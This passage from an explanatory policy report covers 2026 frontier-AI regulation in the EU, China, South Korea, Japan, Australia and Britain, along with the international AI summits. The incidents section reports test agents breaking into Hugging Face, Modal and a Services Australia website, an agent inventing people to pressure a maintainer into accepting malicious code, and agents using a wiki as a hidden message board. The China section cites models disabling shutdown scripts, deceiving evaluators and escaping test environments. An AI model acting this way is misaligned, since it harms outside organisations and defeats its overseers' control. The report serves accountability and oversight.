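In one set, the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft and attack, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Most of the companies contacted were therefore asked about paperwork and copyright rather than catastrophic risk.

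In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen described requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August, so these may be the same requests.

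The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them. That conflicts with Benifei's complaint that the EU found out about the Hugging Face intrusion from a blog post, though he may not have known about the private briefing.

There was no public sign by early December that the AI Office had fined a developer, restricted a model or used its power to evaluate one. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules had already forced companies to hand over information but declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of penalties does not show that the Office has been lenient, but its stronger powers are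 still unproven.

### Access to models released first in the United States

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected American companies in April 2026, Britain's AISI tested it, but European authorities mostly could not. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was discussing the model with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Commission did not answer when asked whether the AI Office had access.

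In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides were still negotiating the terms when the US issued its export order on 12 June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that ENISA was left without access, while Cisco and some other early testers kept a preview version.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

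Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access, and nothing indicates that the AI Office used its legal power to demand it. That power may not help much with a model like Mythos. If a developer offers a model only to selected partners in the United States, it can argue that the model is not on the EU market, so the AI Office has no right to see it. Even for a model sold in Europe, a US export order could forbid what the AI Office requires. An EU official admitted anonymously to AFP that the same problem could arise again.

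### Complaints that the rules burden European firms

Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports that the Omnibus followed pressure from business groups, which argue that the AI Act makes it harder for European companies to compete. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* warns that the Code's extensive requirements for general-purpose models may conflict with how companies already organise compliance and assign responsibility.

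The fines can also take a larger share of a smaller developer's turnover. The maximum is never below €15 million, which is more than 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover under €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of that. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so such a large penalty is unlikely for a small mistake, but a cautious start-up still has to plan for the risk.

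Yet the duties on systemic risk affect few European companies directly. Mistral AI is the only European developer among the signatories that Soares lists, and its American competitors have the same duties when they sell in the EU. Many more European companies build products on other firms' models, and the Act entitles them to technical information about those models. Not all smaller firms want lighter enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence".

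The burden argument is stronger for high-risk systems, which many ordinary companies build or use, and those are the rules the EU postponed.

### Complaints that the AI Office is too weak

Benifei and other critics think the AI Office has too few people for its task. It employs around 125, according to AFP. The Commission announced 38 additional staff in July, but it is unclear whether the 125 includes them. Not all of the Office's staff work on frontier models, since it also promotes AI innovation and now has the extra supervisory duties the Omnibus gave it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says it needs "far more people and technical expertise".

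The Commission can draw on outside help. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has also invited bids for technical work that includes testing AI agents. These arrangements should help the Office understand what companies send it, but they are less likely to replace a permanent testing team like AISI's.

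Politics may limit the AI Office more than staffing does. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Civil-society groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, said that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

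Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to stop offering a model until the company proves that it complies could cost more than a fine and would also deal with the danger directly.

### Models that are still in testing

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that stage. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Regnier added that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects its internal market.

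Both sides have some support in the Act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A model that escapes from a closed test into another company's network doesn't quite fit either category. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

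The AI Office's strongest remedy is to withdraw a model from the market, which it cannot do if the model has never entered the market. Pandit suggests that regulators specify other measures, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. He also notes that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one.

### Comparison with US state laws

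The AI Act applies to models trained with a tenth of the computation that the state laws set as their threshold. It makes evaluation a legal duty, while California mainly requires large developers to follow the frameworks they wrote. The EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious theft of a model's parameters. In California, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured.

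State law is stricter in other ways. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Under the EU Code, developers send the full framework to the AI Office and must publish a summary only where it would help to assess or reduce the risk. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits.

Neither the EU nor any of the three states requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, or sets a maximum level of risk that applies to all developers. None of them can recall an open-weight model after its release. The EU has also shelved its plan for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier for victims to hold developers responsible for harm.

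## Rules in China, South Korea and Japan

China requires companies to pass a check before they offer a generative AI service to the public, a requirement that the EU and the American states lack. The check focuses mostly on what the service writes about politics and society, and covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control much less. South Korea has safety duties for the largest models, backed by small fines. Japan relies on guidance and cooperation.

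### How a Chinese company gets approval for a service

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They regulate services rather than the underlying models, and do not cover research or internal tools, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning it could influence what people think or help them organise. In practice, this includes nearly every public chatbot.

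AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* describes two routes. A company that has developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed a model needs a full filing. A company whose app simply calls a model that has already completed the filing needs only a lighter registration. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed the filing and 598 apps or functions the registration.

A full filing works roughly like this:

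1. The company tests its own service against the official safety requirements and writes an assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the local cyberspace authority, along with its user agreement, records of where its training data came from and an emergency plan.
3. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, tries out the service through accounts and a programming interface that the company provides. It has not usually asked for the model's parameters.
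4. If the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch.

According to Lawfare, the company's tests must cover 31 safety risks in five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

The testing method comes from a 2024 technical document, available in translation from ETO AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

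The company also keeps lists of banned keywords and updates them every week. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which advises companies on compliance, regulators often reject filings because the lists cover too few terms, particularly political ones.

The same 2024 document tells providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself, or helps someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

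### What the filing covers and what it misses

The filing system is good evidence that China constrains its AI companies, contrary to the assumption that it leaves them alone so they can catch up with the United States. In 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. He says the process has since become more like registration, though it still takes many hours of staff time. The CAC can take down a service that has not filed, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

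China does not license models for catastrophic risk. Sheehan said in July 2026 that the required tests did not include cyber capabilities and that companies spent the overwhelming majority of their testing time on content. The CAC can ask for more in individual cases, and it had just made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the filing once Chinese models become as capable as Mythos.

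The registry also tracks families of models, not individual versions, as Qian found in *China's AI Landscape* after studying more than 6,000 records. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share a single entry. A developer could therefore release a far more capable version without a new filing, although it would probably warn the regulator informally. Sheehan describes regular meetings between the CAC and the companies, and thinks it would be self-destructive for a firm to surprise the regulator with a powerful model.

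### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk in detail, but mainly in a document that companies have no legal duty to follow. Under the CAC's guidance, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first edition included a scenario in which AI competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0 covered several risks in more detail, including the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

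TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also covers AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and its preface says self-improving AI could develop beyond human control.

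The framework defines risk more broadly than American or European law does. It includes illegal content, bias and threats to jobs, and it counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies.

The framework sorts risks into five grades, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It recommends measures for each grade but imposes no duties. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. Companies therefore have a reason to follow it, since the same regulator decides on their filings.

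There is little public evidence that they carry out the tests it implies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. None of the major developers had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Companies may test privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But Sheehan also says Chinese companies test for extreme risks far less than American ones, and with less sophistication.

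### The Cybersecurity Law and incident reports

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and brought AI risk into national legislation for the first time. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the new Article 20 commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article is binding, but it does not require developers to do anything specific or limit what a model may do, so it matters mainly as a basis for later rules.

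China's deadlines for incident reports are much shorter than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours. Most network operators must report a cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or above to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The rule covers AI companies because they run networks. It would probably apply if someone stole a model's parameters in a serious breach, but it was not written for cases where a model deceives its developer without causing a cybersecurity incident.

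Under a separate TC260 guide for generative AI services, providers should report a sufficiently serious incident immediately if it has happened five times in 24 hours, affected more than 10,000 users or could harm society. The guide's examples of serious incidents include large data leaks and grave violations of core socialist values. Unlike the four-hour rule, the guide is advice on good practice.

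China may soon regulate AI agents more strictly. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and called on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misconduct. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard and The Straits Times.

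### State testing and export controls

China has no public counterpart to AISI's tests of what frontier models can do. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, describes itself as the Chinese equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models. Sheehan said in July 2026 that China still had no institute with AISI's kind of expertise. The published government assessment of Kimi K3 that month came from Britain and the United States.

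Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration of China's data and technology centre, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safeguards (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

The most direct action on dangerous capabilities has come through trade policy. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed a ban on exporting AI that is highly successful at executing malicious code, escaping sandboxes or replicating itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Exporters of other frontier models would need a licence. A model would count as frontier if it met any one of these criteria:

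- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it ranks in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard.

The leaderboard criterion could cover a distilled model that falls below the compute threshold. But the draft controls exports from China, so a company could still offer the same model to Chinese users. The ministries also propose "automatic" licences for open-source exports, which may be little more than a formality.

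The ban and the licence requirements are still in draft. In the meantime, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies before exporting them. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)).

The proposal may already have changed what companies release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba withheld the parameters of its latest flagship. The proposal is unlikely to be the only reason, since Z.AI was already reviewing GLM-5.3 and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the model in August.

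| Chinese measure | Date | Binding on companies? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment for public services | August 2023 | Yes | Hogue-Spears |
| Four-hour rule for cybersecurity incidents | Issued September 2025 | Yes | Mondaq |
| Emergency guide for generative AI | September 2025 | No | Mondaq |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | 1 January 2026 | No specific duty | DLA Piper |
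| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | No | TC260 |
| Registration of AI exports | 16 October 2026 | Yes | ChinaTalk |
| Export bans and licences for AI | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Not yet | Colville |

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it depends on the field in which people use AI. According to an article in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, ten fields count as "high-impact", including health care, nuclear power, hiring and lending. The article criticises the Act for regulating AI by field when AI agents move freely between fields.

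That criticism leaves out Article 32, which covers AI systems that were trained using at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the Act's enforcement decree, and that also meet criteria set by the Ministry of Science and ICT. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. Large foreign developers without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to submit these results.

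The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. A company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores the ministry's order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so the first fines are unlikely before late January 2027. For a company that can afford to train such a model, the order and the bad publicity would matter far more than the fine.

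### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national plan and guidelines. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. When AI violates people's rights, the government can study the case, advise the company and publish what it learns.

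The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, supports this approach with technical advice. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (adversarial testing). It works with institutes abroad but has no power to demand access to a model or punish a developer.

The case for Japan's approach is that officials can revise guidance quickly, and companies may speak more openly to an adviser than to a regulator. Japanese officials can also read the transparency reports that California requires. But the Act does not require developers to report problems to the government.

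### Whether the state can stop a release

China's regulator, the CAC, has the strongest powers of the three. It can refuse a filing before launch and take down an unfiled service afterwards. It usually acts over content or missing paperwork, though the MiniMax case shows that it can also demand cyber safeguards. Huang and Li report in *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* that in July 2026 officials were discussing a stricter review, which could make developers delay public releases or limit foreign access if a model contained sensitive technology. The talks were at an early stage and focused more on protecting China's technology and infrastructure than on limiting harm elsewhere.

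South Korea's ministry does not approve models before release. It can intervene once it finds a breach, including a failure to assess or reduce risks, but it is unclear under the Act whether an order to stop the breach could take a whole model off the market. Japan's government can only ask a developer to delay release, unless the model breaks some other law.

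## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about reporting

In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real people and organisations outside the tests. The known damage was small, but the incidents showed how quickly victims, governments and the public find out when a model goes beyond what its operators authorised.

### Hugging Face

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face to 9 July. Information Age reported that Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion before the company and OpenAI were in touch. Hugging Face announced the breach on 17 July, Australian time, without naming the AI responsible, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*.

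OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. The public heard about the attack roughly a week after it began and learned who was responsible after twelve days. European officials have said OpenAI told the Commission before it told the public.

Other details emerged gradually. Reuters was the first to report that the models had also reached Modal Labs, another technology company, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then confirmed that the models had broken into four accounts on four services, which it did not name. It initially blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In its later technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model about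 the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report this incident. Under the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 July, five days after it made the connection. California's SB 53 might also have applied, because it covers models that deceive their developers, and OpenAI says its models communicated through unauthorised channels during the test. California keeps these reports confidential, so the public would not know if OpenAI had filed one.

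### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own records, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The law firm Sparke Helmore reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had found its models had gained access to outside organisations during testing. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check how soon it told those organisations.

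Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million test transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

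OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for it. A fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 4 August. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. These may well be the incidents Anthropic described.

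SB 53 probably did not require a report in any of these cases, because nobody was hurt and the models do not appear to have deceived their developers. The models appear to have attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise.

### AISI's own incident

AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, while its staff were comparing two simulated networks. The staff ran seven models on the networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

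In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded.

The rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, is not a reliable estimate of how often models behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

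AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and had published its account by the next day, after informing GitHub, where much of the activity took place. State reporting laws apply to developers, so they did not require AISI to report anything.

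AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of giving agents internet access as models improved. It has since tightened its security. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and live monitoring can block an action. AISI also began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review with METR.

In September, UK AISI published a new evaluation of the same kind of behaviour. It reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

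### The breach of an Australian government website

In June an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it had trouble getting the figures, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia. It read internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

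Neither the agency nor Australia's security services noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it while searching through earlier tests and training after the Hugging Face attack. The dates below come mainly from government emails and text messages released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in chronological order.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
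|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
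| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent the email. It sent it to an address meant for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The agency then rated the incident as "low impact", and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on the same day as the prime minister's office, after a ministerial aide asked whether anyone had told it.

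The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The statement also described less serious activity involving three other Australian agencies.

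No Australian law required OpenAI to tell the government about the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### The Australian case under American and European rules

Would the reporting rules in California, New York, Illinois or the EU have done better? Some of the facts are not public, so the comparison below assumes that:

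- the model's training used more than 10^26 operations, enough for it to count as a frontier model in all four places;
- OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August;
- New York and Illinois define a reportable incident much as California does.

California's SB 53 was in force but probably did not require a report of the breach. Nobody stole the model's parameters. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, so it does not meet the law's test for loss of control, and it did far too little harm to count as a catastrophic risk. The law also covers models that deceive their developer. This model got past Services Australia's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

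Even if such evidence existed, OpenAI would have had to report only if it also judged that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report would then have been due by 27 August. Large developers also send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and the breach might have appeared in one of these, but only if OpenAI had included it in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

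New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline, which would have expired on 15 August, but neither state's reporting duty was in force. Even if it had been, the shorter deadline would have made no difference if the breach was not a reportable incident.

The EU has the strongest argument that a report was required. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 17 August. OpenAI could argue that reading aggregate statistics and internal files on one website was not serious enough. It could also argue that the AI Act did not apply, because the website was outside Europe and the model was still an internal experiment, a stage the Act may not cover.

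| Rules | In force in August 2026 | Report required | Deadline if required | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Probably not | 15 August | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably not | 15 August | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
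| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Arguable | 17 August | AI Office |

OpenAI's email to Australia came two weeks after the latest of these deadlines. But even a report filed on time would have gone to officials in Sacramento, Albany, Springfield or Brussels. These rules do not require a developer whose model breaks into an organisation to notify that organisation or its government, so Australia would have had to rely on a foreign regulator to pass on the warning.

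### What voluntary disclosure achieved

Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the companies themselves. OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs, and without that review Australia might never have learned that a model had been inside a government website. On 24 July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face attack, nobody in the government knew about the breach at Services Australia five weeks earlier.

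A reporting deadline would not have led to an earlier discovery, because the countdown starts only when a company finds something. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records without a specific legal order, and both published findings that embarrassed them.

But OpenAI acted much faster when someone outside the company already knew about the incident. Hugging Face had announced its breach and was looking for the culprit, and OpenAI came forward a day after making the connection. In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI knew, and it waited at least 29 days. Two cases cannot prove a pattern, and OpenAI was working through a very large set of records, but it needed only to send an email. It has since apologised for not acting sooner.

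Other disclosures were delayed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported in September that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents using the site as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), in July the security company Penligent listed eight aspects of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had yet to explain, including what the models had accessed. OpenAI has since published a full technical report, but it chose when to publish and what to include.

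Governments may also prefer to keep incidents quiet. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Officials had a reason to secure the website before drawing attention to it, but the agency had already dealt with the flaw by taking the site offline, and the public still waited another six days to hear about it.

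The public record therefore supports the critics on timing and detail, but the companies have the better argument on detection. Nobody can say what share of incidents has become public, because outsiders can't see the records that would show the rest.

OpenAI announced a new disclosure framework in September. According to news reports quoted in the Australian emails, it promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The commitment is clearer than what it had before, but OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready. It has also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian breach.

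### New reporting rules in Australia and Britain

Albanese ordered a rapid review of the breach and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions. A new regulator would enforce it. The reporting deadline is still undecided, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

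The Australian plan would cover a case like the Medicare breach more clearly than California's law does, because the plan does not appear to require deaths or injuries. The review also recommended considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from causing harm. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

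A company may hesitate to report an incident if regulators could use the report to punish it. A parliamentary committee therefore recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must hand over about possible unauthorised activity, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

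Britain is using a bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 12 October the government said it would look at how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the announcement placed no obligation on developers. She warned that reporting duties might apply only to the "victims", meaning operators of essential services (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

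A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, the amendment would answer part of Polo's objection, though Britain could struggle to enforce the power against foreign companies.

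Members of the House of Lords have proposed going further. Lord Tarassenko wants to give AISI powers in law, and Lord Birt wants a single regulator for cyber resilience, an idea the government has so far rejected. The government's own amendment leaves much to later regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Those regulations could determine whether a developer in OpenAI's position must report a breach, and how quickly.

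## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments had expected AI to cause problems across borders, as it did in the Australian breach. At the first AI summit, in 2023, they agreed that many of AI's risks are international and should be addressed through cooperation. Three summits have followed, and none has produced a binding rule.

### How a summit works

The host government sets the theme and drafts a declaration, and officials from the other countries negotiate the wording before their leaders arrive. Before the New Delhi summit, for example, EU officials sent member states' delegations a revised draft with the number of participating countries still blank, as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows. Each government then decides whether to endorse the final text. The host can also publish its own account of the discussions, as the UK government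 did in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

Companies make separate pledges, which the host usually announces. A government that ignores a declaration or a company that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment but no penalty, unless national law imposes the same duty.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the first declaration, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

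The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country, but no government promised to restrict a model.

Four major developers also agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). AISI's access still depends on developers' cooperation, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed.

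### Seoul, May 2024

Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration in Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. China took part in the discussions but signed neither. It signed the Paris statement the following year, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

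The ministers described two severe risks in some detail. A model might help a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out with companies and researchers when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called this the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds.

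Those shared thresholds would have given governments a common point at which to demand stronger safeguards, but the New Delhi declaration, 21 months later, does not mention them. Compute thresholds cannot replace them, because they do not define how much danger is acceptable.

### Paris, February 2025

At France's AI Action Summit, 61 signatories, including China, India and the African Union, backed a statement on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

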